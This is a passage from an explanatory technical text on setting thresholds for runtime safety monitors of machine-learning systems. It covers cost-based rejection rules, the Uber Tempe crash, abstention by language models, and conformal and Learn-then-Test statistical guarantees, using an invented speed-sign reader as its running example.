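An error budget limits missed errors but does not count the harm that rejections cause. In the invented example, one in 10,000 misreadings that are acted on causes harm, and the target is one harm per million hours. The table adds the harm from the fallback, under two assumptions about how often a rejection leads to harm.

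| Threshold | Harms per million hours if 1 in 2 million rejections causes harm | Harms per million hours if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 16.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.90 | 6.7 | 19.4 |
| 0.99 | 3.2 | 44.9 |

With the safer fallback, 0.99 is the best of the three thresholds, but the resulting harm is still three times what the target allows. Chow's rule finds the threshold with the lowest total cost, but that cost may still be too high.

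With the more dangerous fallback, the only threshold that meets the error budget causes more harm than having no monitor. A threshold of 0.90 causes the least harm, but still far too much. Changing the threshold can't solve the problem, so the developers would have to improve the fallback or find a score that better separates errors from correct outputs.

### Uncertain probabilities and limits on rejection

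Chow's rule needs calibrated confidence. In the earlier example of readings on rainy evenings, those with scores above 0.9 had an average confidence of 0.96, but only 90 per cent were correct. If an error costs 20 times as much as a rejection, the threshold is 0.95, so the monitor accepts a reading with a score of 0.96. But that reading has a one in ten chance of being wrong, so accepting it has twice the expected cost of rejecting it.

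The score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether an output has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. Engineers should therefore check calibration most carefully near the threshold.

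According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities have large errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help if the sign reader were overconfident about 80 signs but not about 30 signs.

Another solution is to count the outcomes at each threshold on labelled data, as in the table of three thresholds. This works even if a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 per cent chance of being correct. Choosing a threshold this way still requires estimates of the costs, and test data that resemble the conditions in use.

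When the costs are too uncertain, engineers can limit rejections directly. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the rejection rate below a fixed limit. The paper then proposes a separate limit for each of two classes, so that a classifier can't meet the overall limit by rejecting one class far more than the other. If drivers would tolerate two rejections an hour from the sign reader, the developers would choose 0.90 from the three thresholds. That threshold would leave 30 missed errors in 10,000 readings, six times the budget, and no threshold in the table meets both the budget and the drivers' limit.

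In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, 17.6 per cent of the images that the best combination of monitors accepted still had wrong outputs. If an error is more than 1 ÷ 0.176, or about 5.7, times as bad as a rejection, it would be better to reject every image and land without the detector. An error in locating a runway could easily be worse than that, although the experiment's strict definition of an error includes some that may be harmless.

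### Rules that leave out the costs

Many engineers avoid estimating costs by choosing the threshold that gives the best value of a standard statistical measure. Three rules are common:

- F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified.
- The geometric mean combines the share of errors caught with the share of correct outputs accepted. It is the square root of their product.
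- The 95 per cent rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs in the test data.

The table applies them to the invented sign reader.

| Measure | At 0.70 | At 0.90 | At 0.99 | Threshold the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correct readings accepted | 99.0% | 94.9% | 79.6% | Just below 0.90 |

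None of the rules selects the threshold that meets the error budget. Each amounts to a judgement about costs that the engineers make without noticing.

For F1, a little algebra reveals the judgement:

F1 = 2 × errors caught ÷ (all rejections + all errors)

One more rejection adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and adds 2 to the numerator if the output is wrong. On average, it raises F1 only if the output's chance of being wrong is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.57, that chance must be above 0.29, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives when an error costs 3.5 times as much as a rejection. If a better monitor reached an F1 of 0.8, the implied cost of an error would fall to 2.5 rejections, even though a misread sign would do the same harm.

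The geometric mean gives roughly equal importance to missing 1 per cent of the errors and rejecting 1 per cent of the correct outputs. For the sign reader, these percentages correspond to 2 missed errors and 98 false alarms, so a missed error counts as much as about 49 false alarms. If retraining reduced the error rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent, a missed error would count as much as 249 false alarms. The implied cost again changes, although misreadings are no more dangerous.

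The 95 per cent rule is convenient because engineers can apply it without collecting any errors, but it doesn't show how many errors the monitor will miss. It also produces one false alarm for every 20 correct outputs, even if the model never makes a mistake. For the sign reader, that is about one false alarm an hour.

Dang and colleagues compared such rules in 216 experiments for each way of assembling the tuning data. Because tuning with plain F1 sometimes made the monitor reject everything, they also tried balancing the data by repeating examples from the rarer group, whether errors or correct outputs. Using F1 on the balanced data generally caught more errors than using the geometric mean but raised more false alarms. The make-up of the test data can matter as much as the monitor. In the sign-reader example, repeating the wrong readings until they are as numerous as the correct ones moves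 the threshold with the highest F1 from 0.70 to 0.99, though its lead is very small.

Dang and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that suits the system's objectives, which is sensible for research comparisons. For a safety monitor, it is better to state the cost ratio directly so that others can question it.

### Weighing outcomes by their consequences

Comparing monitors by the number of errors they miss can also favour the wrong one. Suppose one monitor for the sign reader misses 30 errors, including 2 in which a 30 sign was read as an 80, and another misses only 20, including 5 of that kind. If each of these dangerous misreadings costs 100 and every other error costs 5, the first monitor's missed errors cost 340 in total and the second's cost 575.

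The general measures that Guerin and colleagues define allow for such differences. For each output, they add up safety scores for everything that happens afterwards, until the end of the drive or flight. They do the same for progress with the mission. The measures are averages over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs:

- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
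- Availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

The scores should come from the system's safety analysis. In the simulated pedestrian test, for example, each frame with a collision scored −1 for safety, and each frame with the car moving scored 1 for the mission. Counting errors is the special case of this scoring in which every missed error subtracts one unit of safety and every false alarm subtracts one unit of progress.

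In their drone example, Guerin and colleagues used 420 aerial images, some of them altered to simulate fog, blur and other faults. They first counted the unsafe landing zones that the monitor rejected, which gave a safety gain of 0.805, and those it accepted, which gave a residual hazard of 0.195. They then compared the safety of the landing zone the drone finally chose with and without the monitor. Safety gain fell to 0.108 and residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed about a third of the hazard. The simple count did not include the danger that false alarms pose to a drone in an emergency. Safety gain can be negative if the monitor rejects good zones.

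These measures require predicting what happens after each output, usually with a simulator. For the sign reader, a short list of misreadings and their costs may be enough.

### Repeated frames

A threshold that seems reasonable for single images can be unusable on video. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of them will raise 360 false alarms an hour.

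A common remedy is to act only when the monitor rejects several frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would then respond to a false alarm about once every 28 hours.

But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a false alarm in one is likely to be followed by another in the next. Suppose that happens nine times in ten. The 360 false alarms then come in about 36 bursts an hour, each lasting ten frames on average. Of these bursts, 81 per cent last at least three frames, so the car responds to about 29 an hour, 800 times the rate calculated for independent frames. Developers should therefore measure the rate of false alarms on recorded drives instead of multiplying single-frame rates together.

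Waiting also delays the response to real errors. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres in that time. A monitor that flags only some of the wrong frames takes longer still. If it has an 80 per cent chance of flagging each wrong frame, independently of the others, it flags any given three in a row only 51 per cent of the time.

### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

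On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a one-second delay that Uber had built into emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. Uber called this delay "action suppression".

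Uber feared that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that didn't exist. When the software detected an emergency that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up very quickly, it held off braking for one second. In that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car braked at up to 7 m/s² if that could still prevent the collision. If the collision could no longer be prevented that way, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually.

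The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

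Without the delay, the car would have had about 22 metres to brake. Braking at a constant 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph. However, Uber had also capped the increase in braking at 5 m/s² per second. At that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, so removing the delay alone would have helped much less.

Unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous, because a following car may not stop in time. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't separate out the crashes that followed hard braking.

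Uber's design made sense only if the operator would respond to real emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, so it had reason to doubt that an operator would always be watching.

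The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response can be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a decision not to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber thereby assigned no value to turning a fatal impact into a survivable one.

Uber later shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. It also let braking build up four times as fast, and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests that the delay may have been unnecessary, but Uber had also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so the result doesn't show what would happen on faster roads.

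### Language models that can decline to answer

A similar choice arises when a language model can either answer a question or reply "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most tests encourage models to guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit.

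It proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model that is correct with probability *p* should answer when:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) > 0, or *p* > *t*

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which doesn't match its formula.) This scoring is another form of Chow's rule. Compared with a correct answer, declining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) points. The ratio of these losses is 1 − *t*, and Chow's rule subtracts it from 1 to give a threshold of *t*.

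The paper considers it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the question and the user. It accepts somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. That works for a test, where the aim is to compare models fairly. But a hospital using a model to answer questions about drug doses still has to consider the harm a wrong dose could cause.

Models have an implicit confidence threshold for answering even when nobody specifies one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, declined to answer only when its confidence fell to about 39 per cent. By Chow's rule, that threshold would be right if a wrong answer were only 1.6 times as bad as declining.

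Stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this share to 91 per cent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share slightly, by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

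The models were evidently responding to the wording rather than the number. In a separate test, Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. Larger models may do better. Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more often as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than if they had declined every question.

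Engineers can instead apply the threshold outside the model, as a runtime monitor does. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was true, recalibrated the estimates on labelled answers, and accepted only answers above the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can't increase the number of answers. The external threshold clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When Moon calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another, the external threshold did worse than the instruction at 0.75.

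Classifiers that block harmful requests to a chatbot involve the same trade-off, and harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It then blocks about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, but not if it is only 100 times as bad.

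## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

At a threshold of 0.99, the invented speed-sign reader's monitor missed 5 errors in 10,000 test readings, which is exactly its error budget. It might have missed 2 or 9 in a different 10,000, so this result doesn't show that the monitor will stay within budget on the road. Several methods account for this chance variation when choosing a threshold, but their guarantees differ. On the same 10,000 readings, one method allows 4 missed errors and another only 1.

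### Why a passing threshold can exceed the budget

Suppose the true rate of missed errors at 0.99 is 10 in 10,000, twice the budget. A test of 10,000 readings would still show 5 or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Engineers express this uncertainty with an upper confidence bound. For *k* missed errors in *n* independent readings, the one-sided 95 per cent bound is the rate *p* at which a test would show *k* or fewer only 5 per cent of the time:

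Sum over *j* from 0 to *k* of (*n* choose *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05

With *k* = 0, this gives the rule for tests without errors. With 5 missed errors in 10,000 readings, the bound is about 10.5 in 10,000, so the test can't rule out a rate twice the budget.

Choosing the threshold on the same data adds to the problem. If the developers try many thresholds and keep the most lenient one that passes, they tend to pick one that passed by luck. They can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled readings and testing it on another. But labels are expensive, so many methods use a single calibration set (labelled data that the model didn't train on) both to choose the threshold and to support the guarantee.

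### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, turns a model's output into a set of possible answers. Its split version keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Suppose the invented sign reader's developers have only nine calibration signs and want the set to contain the true limit at least 80 per cent of the time:

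1. For each calibration sign, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true limit from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores. Here they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Multiply the number of signs plus one by the target, and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70.
4. For a new sign, include every limit that would score 0.70 or less, which means every limit with a probability of at least 0.30.

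If the model's probabilities for a new sign are 0.867 for 80, 0.117 for 50 and 0.016 for 30, the set contains only 80. If they are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the set contains 80 and 50. A monitor can accept a reading when the set contains exactly one speed limit and reject it otherwise.

If the new sign comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight. In that case, the set contains the true limit. This guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a poor one produces larger sets and therefore more rejections.

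In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of outputs that a monitor accepts. The monitor accepts a wrong reading only if the set leaves out the true limit, so at most 20 per cent of all readings are both wrong and accepted. But if the monitor accepts only half the readings, up to 40 per cent of the accepted ones could be wrong.

Nine signs are too few for a target of 95 per cent, because step 3 would use the tenth score and there are only nine. That target needs at least 19 signs, and a limit of 5 errors in 10,000 needs at least 1,999.

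### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from sets that leave out the right answer to any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Missed errors qualify, because raising the threshold can turn a missed error into a caught one but never the reverse. For a monitor, the method works as follows:

1. Count the missed errors *k* among *n* calibration readings at each threshold.
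2. Calculate (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).
3. Choose the most lenient threshold at which the result is within the error budget.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next reading as a missed error, which is the worst case. In the invented example, 4 missed errors give 5 ÷ 10,001, just below the budget of 0.0005. Five missed errors would give 6 ÷ 10,001, which is too high. The developers would therefore need a threshold slightly above 0.99.

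The method guarantees that the chance of a missed error on the next reading is within the budget on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is taken over possible calibration sets as well as possible new inputs. The developers of the sign reader have only one calibration set, so the guarantee does not ensure that their own threshold meets the budget. If they can place the threshold anywhere, about 44 per cent of possible calibration sets would give a threshold whose true rate of missed errors exceeds the budget, and about one set in 20 would give a rate above 9 in 10,000. The average stays within the budget because other calibration sets give overly strict thresholds.

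An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows a similar spread. They calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10 per cent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, it missed 9.87 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10 per cent in many individual divisions.

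### Guarantees with high probability

Developers who want to trust their own calibration set can require the 95 per cent upper bound to stay within the budget. The table compares this approach with conformal risk control for the invented example of 10,000 readings, assuming for the bound that the developers fixed the threshold in advance.

| Missed errors in 10,000 | 95 per cent upper bound per 10,000 | Conformal risk control | 95 per cent bound |
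|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Passes | Passes |
| 1 | 4.7 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 6.3 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 9.2 | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 10.5 | Fails | Fails |

The stricter promise makes it harder for a good monitor to pass. If the true rate at the fixed threshold were 2.5 in 10,000, half the budget, the monitor would meet the 95 per cent bound in only 29 per cent of tests, although it would have 4 or fewer missed errors in 89 per cent of them.

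More data narrow the difference. The next table gives the number of missed errors that each method allows for the same budget.

| Calibration readings | Conformal risk control allows | 95 per cent bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | Can't pass |
| 6,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 24 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 49 | 38 |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the high-probability guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough calibration data. Many safety monitors meet both conditions, although collecting enough data takes effort. An average guarantee makes more sense for a developer who calibrates many separate monitors and cares about their combined error rate.

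### Selection with guaranteed risk

The 95 per cent bound in the table applies to a threshold fixed in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to search for the threshold while keeping such a guarantee. They wanted an alternative to Chow's rule because it is hard to put a meaningful cost on, for example, disengaging an autopilot. The user specifies a limit on the error rate among accepted outputs and the probability *δ* with which the guarantee may fail. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

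1. Sort the calibration outputs by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Calculate the upper bound on the error rate among the accepted outputs.
3. If the bound is below the limit, try a more lenient threshold. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
4. Keep halving the range until about log₂ *n* thresholds have had a turn.

Each bound has a chance of being too low, and these chances can add up. The algorithm therefore divides *δ* by the number of thresholds it tries. With 10,000 readings it tries 14, so a 95 per cent guarantee overall requires each bound to hold with about 99.6 per cent confidence. This correction makes each bound higher. If the invented sign reader had to keep errors among accepted readings below 5 in 10,000, even 10,000 accepted readings without an error would give a bound of 5.6 in 10,000, which is above the limit.

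Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on three collections of photographs. They set *δ* to 0.001 and used half of each validation set for calibration and the other half for testing. The table shows some of their results.

| Images and network | Limit on error among accepted | Error on test images | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
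| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses allowed | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

When the network had only one guess per image, it made more mistakes, so it had to reject many more images to meet the same 2 per cent limit. The test errors stayed within the limits, but the printed guarantees look too strong. In the CIFAR-10 case, the calibration data contained about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted images. The paper's formula then gives an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence, even before the correction for trying several thresholds, whereas the printed bound is 0.99 per cent.

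### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is above the limit.
3. Calculate a *p*-value, here the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the limit.
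4. Keep the thresholds whose *p*-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
5. Use any threshold that remains, such as the most lenient.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every remaining threshold meets the limit. If none remains, the method recommends no threshold, and the developers need more data or a better score.

The simplest adjustment in step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of candidates. In the invented example, one missed error in 10,000 has a *p*-value of 0.040, which passes at 0.05 with only one candidate. With three candidates, the *p*-value has to be below 0.017, so only a threshold with no missed errors can pass. With eight or more, even a threshold with no missed errors fails.

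Fixed-sequence testing avoids this drawback when the developers know roughly which thresholds are safest. They test the strictest threshold first, at the full 5 per cent level, then the next strictest, and stop at the first failure. They need no correction because they can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. For the sign reader, the developers could start near 1, lower the threshold until a second missed error appears, and use the last threshold that had only one.

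### Error rates that rise with the threshold

Raising the threshold cannot increase missed errors as a share of all outputs, but it can increase the error rate among accepted outputs, because rejecting correct outputs shrinks the number accepted. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.95, the invented monitor accepts 1,000 readings, 10 of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.97 rejects 1 wrong reading and 399 correct ones, leaving 9 errors among 600 accepted readings. The error rate has risen from 1 to 1.5 per cent. This can happen when a model makes some of its mistakes with very high confidence.

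Conformal risk control doesn't work for a loss that can rise in this way. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case in which the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. They also show that the guarantee holds if each example's loss at a threshold is replaced with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This makes the method very conservative unless the loss falls almost steadily. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) examines this remedy further. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a different approach and shows that the guarantee can still hold if the algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that one extra example hardly changes its result.

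Learn then Test doesn't need a steadily falling error rate because it tests each threshold separately. If the error rate rises, fixed-sequence testing may stop early, but the guarantee still holds. Selection with guaranteed risk doesn't need one for its bounds either, but its search can move in the wrong direction and miss a better threshold.

The error rate among accepted outputs tends to fall as the threshold rises, though not always steadily. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites this tendency as its reason for using fixed-sequence testing instead of the Bonferroni correction to set thresholds for seven language models that can decline to answer.

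Angelopoulos and colleagues also used Learn then Test to set two thresholds together. One was set so that a monitor would reject at most 5 per cent of familiar images as unfamiliar. The other was set so that the prediction sets for the remaining images would leave out the right answer at most 1 per cent of the time. With 8,000 calibration images and *δ* at 10 per cent, the most efficient version of the method exceeded at least one limit in about 10 per cent of random divisions of the data, as the guarantee permits. It also flagged more than 99 per cent of images from a different collection as unfamiliar.

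The two error rates are easy to confuse. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to software agents that operate phone apps, and counts the harmful actions that the agent carries out. It says a limit of 1 per cent means that at most 1 per cent of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula divides this count by all proposed actions, including those the monitor blocks. If the agent carries out only 40 per cent of its proposals, up to 2.5 per cent of the actions it takes could be harmful. Developers should treat the total risk from accepted outputs and the risk per accepted output as separate targets, as *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) does.

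### Monitors for traffic signs and a robot

In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) built a conformal monitor for a neural network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The monitor rejects an output when the prediction set contains several signs. It gives a different signal when the set is empty, since the image may be out-of-distribution. For one image of a left-turn sign, the set contained four signs at an allowed error rate of 0.1 per cent, two at 0.3 per cent, and only the correct sign at 1.8 per cent.

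They tried several scores and tested the same approach on a robot that follows a wall using 24 ultrasound sensors. The table shows their results at a limit of 1 per cent.

| Task and score | Sets without the right answer | Sets with several answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, labels of the 15 most similar training images | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Signs, gap between softmax probabilities | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Robot, labels of the 15 most similar training cases | 0.9% | 63% |
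| Robot, relative distance to the nearest training cases | 1.8% | 43.6% |

Conformal prediction controls errors even for a weak model, but it may have to reject too many outputs for the model to be useful. The sign network was wrong on 3.5 per cent of test images without the monitor, so the monitor with the first score removed about two thirds of the errors while rejecting few outputs. The robot's network was wrong 13.2 per cent of the time, and keeping errors near 1 per cent meant rejecting most of its outputs.

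The score also has to be informative. The first score measured similarity using the network's internal values. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos compared raw pixels instead, every sign image produced several possible answers at the 1 per cent limit.

The robot error rate of 1.8 per cent is well above the 1 per cent limit, but the test contained only about 546 cases. That means about 10 errors where 5 would be expected, which could be chance. With the first score, the monitor took about 7 milliseconds per sign image, which is fast enough for a car, but a 1 per cent limit is 20 times the invented sign reader's error budget.

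### Margins around a runway

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, used conformal prediction to enlarge a model's output instead of rejecting it. Their models draw a box around the runway in an image from a landing aircraft. The landing system then crops the image to that box and searches it for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts off a corner can spoil the estimate of the aircraft's position.

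The two models scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the true box, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when a correct box also had to contain the whole runway. Zouzou and colleagues measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short in the calibration data and moved that side outwards accordingly.

They aimed for boxes that contained the whole runway at least 70 per cent of the time. Because any of the four sides can fall short, they allowed each side a quarter of the 30 per cent error rate. This is another Bonferroni correction, and it was cautious in this case, since the boxes contained the whole runway 73.9 to 77.1 per cent of the time. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the model and method.

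These margins are small, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system. A stricter target would need wider margins, and a box that is too wide makes the corners harder to locate precisely. Margins also can't help when the model finds no runway.

### Language models that agree on a wrong answer

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) applies this approach to language models that make the same mistake repeatedly. The models answered medical questions by consensus over several rounds. In tests with three underlying models and three question sets, the final level of agreement was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

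The monitor therefore examined how the models had reached agreement, including how varied their reasons were and how well a unanimous answer held up against counter-evidence. These signals separated correct answers from wrong ones, even among unanimous answers. Using these signals, Learn then Test, applied separately to different groups of cases, certified that the system could answer some of the unanimous cases within the chosen error limit.

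The limits in such work are still loose for a safety-critical system. The language-model study that used fixed-sequence testing set limits of 5 to 25 per cent for one group of common-sense questions. Even the strictest limit was 100 times the invented sign reader's budget.

### When calibration data differ from use

All these guarantees require calibration data that represent the outputs the monitor will check. Conformal methods require the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. Selection with guaranteed risk and Learn then Test assume that the examples are independent and come from one distribution.

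Even a small difference between the calibration data and the data in use can exceed a tight budget for missed errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the signs the hypothetical sign reader processes in use are temporary roadworks signs, which were missing from the calibration data. If the car acts on a misreading of one in ten of these, they add 10 missed errors in 10,000 readings, which is twice the budget.

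This problem arises routinely when robots take on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor on a robot's successful runs and then uses it on tasks the robot hasn't tried before, where the paper acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately. Because the calibration uses only successful runs, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

If the developers know how conditions in use differ from those in the calibration data, they can give some calibration examples more weight. For instance, if rain is twice as common in use as in the calibration data, readings in rain should count for more. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control still works with correct weights. But weights can't make up for conditions that are missing from the calibration data, such as the roadworks signs. Engineers can also adjust the threshold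 during operation, as the next section explains.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

Even with representative data, a guarantee that holds on average over all inputs can fail for some of them. *Certified Abstention for Provably-Unidentifiable Index-Phase Recovery in Image Registration* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to image alignment, warns that the method limits the average error but doesn't certify any individual output.

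In the invented example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 calibration readings come from villages, and that 3 of the 4 missed errors happened there. The threshold still meets the requirement of conformal risk control, but the observed rate in villages is 30 in 10,000, six times the budget, and villages are where a misread sign is most dangerous.

Group-wise calibration uses each group's data to set a separate threshold for that group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for language models that operate other software by filling in the fields of a command. It groups the fields by role and gives each role its own threshold and risk limit. For a payment, the recipient and the description might be separate roles, since a wrong recipient does more harm than a wrong description. The monitor can then block one field without rejecting the whole command.

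The main drawback is the amount of data required. With 1,000 village readings and no missed errors, the lowest limit that conformal risk control can certify is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 10 in 10,000. Certifying a limit of 5 in 10,000 would take at least 1,999 village readings, and a 95 per cent bound would take about 6,000. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* combines roles that it can't certify individually into one high-risk group. This makes a guarantee possible, but again only on average, so one role can still exceed its limit.

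If the car can't reliably detect which group a reading belongs to, the developers can calculate a threshold for each group and use the strictest everywhere. This protects every group they calibrated but causes more false alarms on open roads. It doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to define, such as signs in an unusual typeface.

### Error rates and harm

A guarantee on missed errors is a guarantee on harm only if the error budget is right, and the budget depends on a rough estimate of how often a misreading causes harm. Collecting more calibration readings doesn't improve that estimate, because these readings measure how often the model is wrong but not the consequences of its errors.

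Developers can account for some differences in severity by giving each missed error a loss between 0 and 1. In the invented example, reading a 30 sign as 80 might have a loss of 1, while reading a 50 sign as 60 might have a loss of 0.01. Conformal risk control then adds up the losses instead of counting errors, and the limit applies to the average loss. Developers still have to justify these values with a safety analysis.

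Harm from rejections is harder to include because the total harm can fall and then rise as the threshold increases, as it did with the more dangerous fallback in the earlier example. Ordinary conformal risk control can't handle a loss that changes direction, but Learn then Test can if the developers have a credible estimate of how often a rejection leads to harm.

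## When conditions change after the threshold is set

A runtime monitor has to catch problems its developers didn't foresee, but they set its threshold using data they already have. Suppose the developers of the speed-sign reader calibrate its monitor with clean cameras, and after a year of driving, a film of dirt covers many lenses. The threshold is still 0.99, but more misreadings may now score above it, and nothing in the car shows this. Developers can prepare for changes they expect, compare incoming data with the training data, or adjust the threshold automatically. With any of these methods, people still have to check accepted outputs and decide when the threshold needs to change.

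### Tuning for an unknown threat

Dang and colleagues measured how well monitors cope with a threat that was missing from their tuning data. They used three collections of small images, two showing everyday objects and animals (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100) and one showing house numbers (SVHN). For each collection they took two neural networks, and they gave each network four monitors, which used maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and box abstraction. Each of the resulting 24 monitors faced nine threats:

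- three sets of images showing things for which the network had no label
- three alterations, which made images brighter, pixelated or blurred
- three kinds of adversarial attack, which change an image slightly so that the network gets it wrong.

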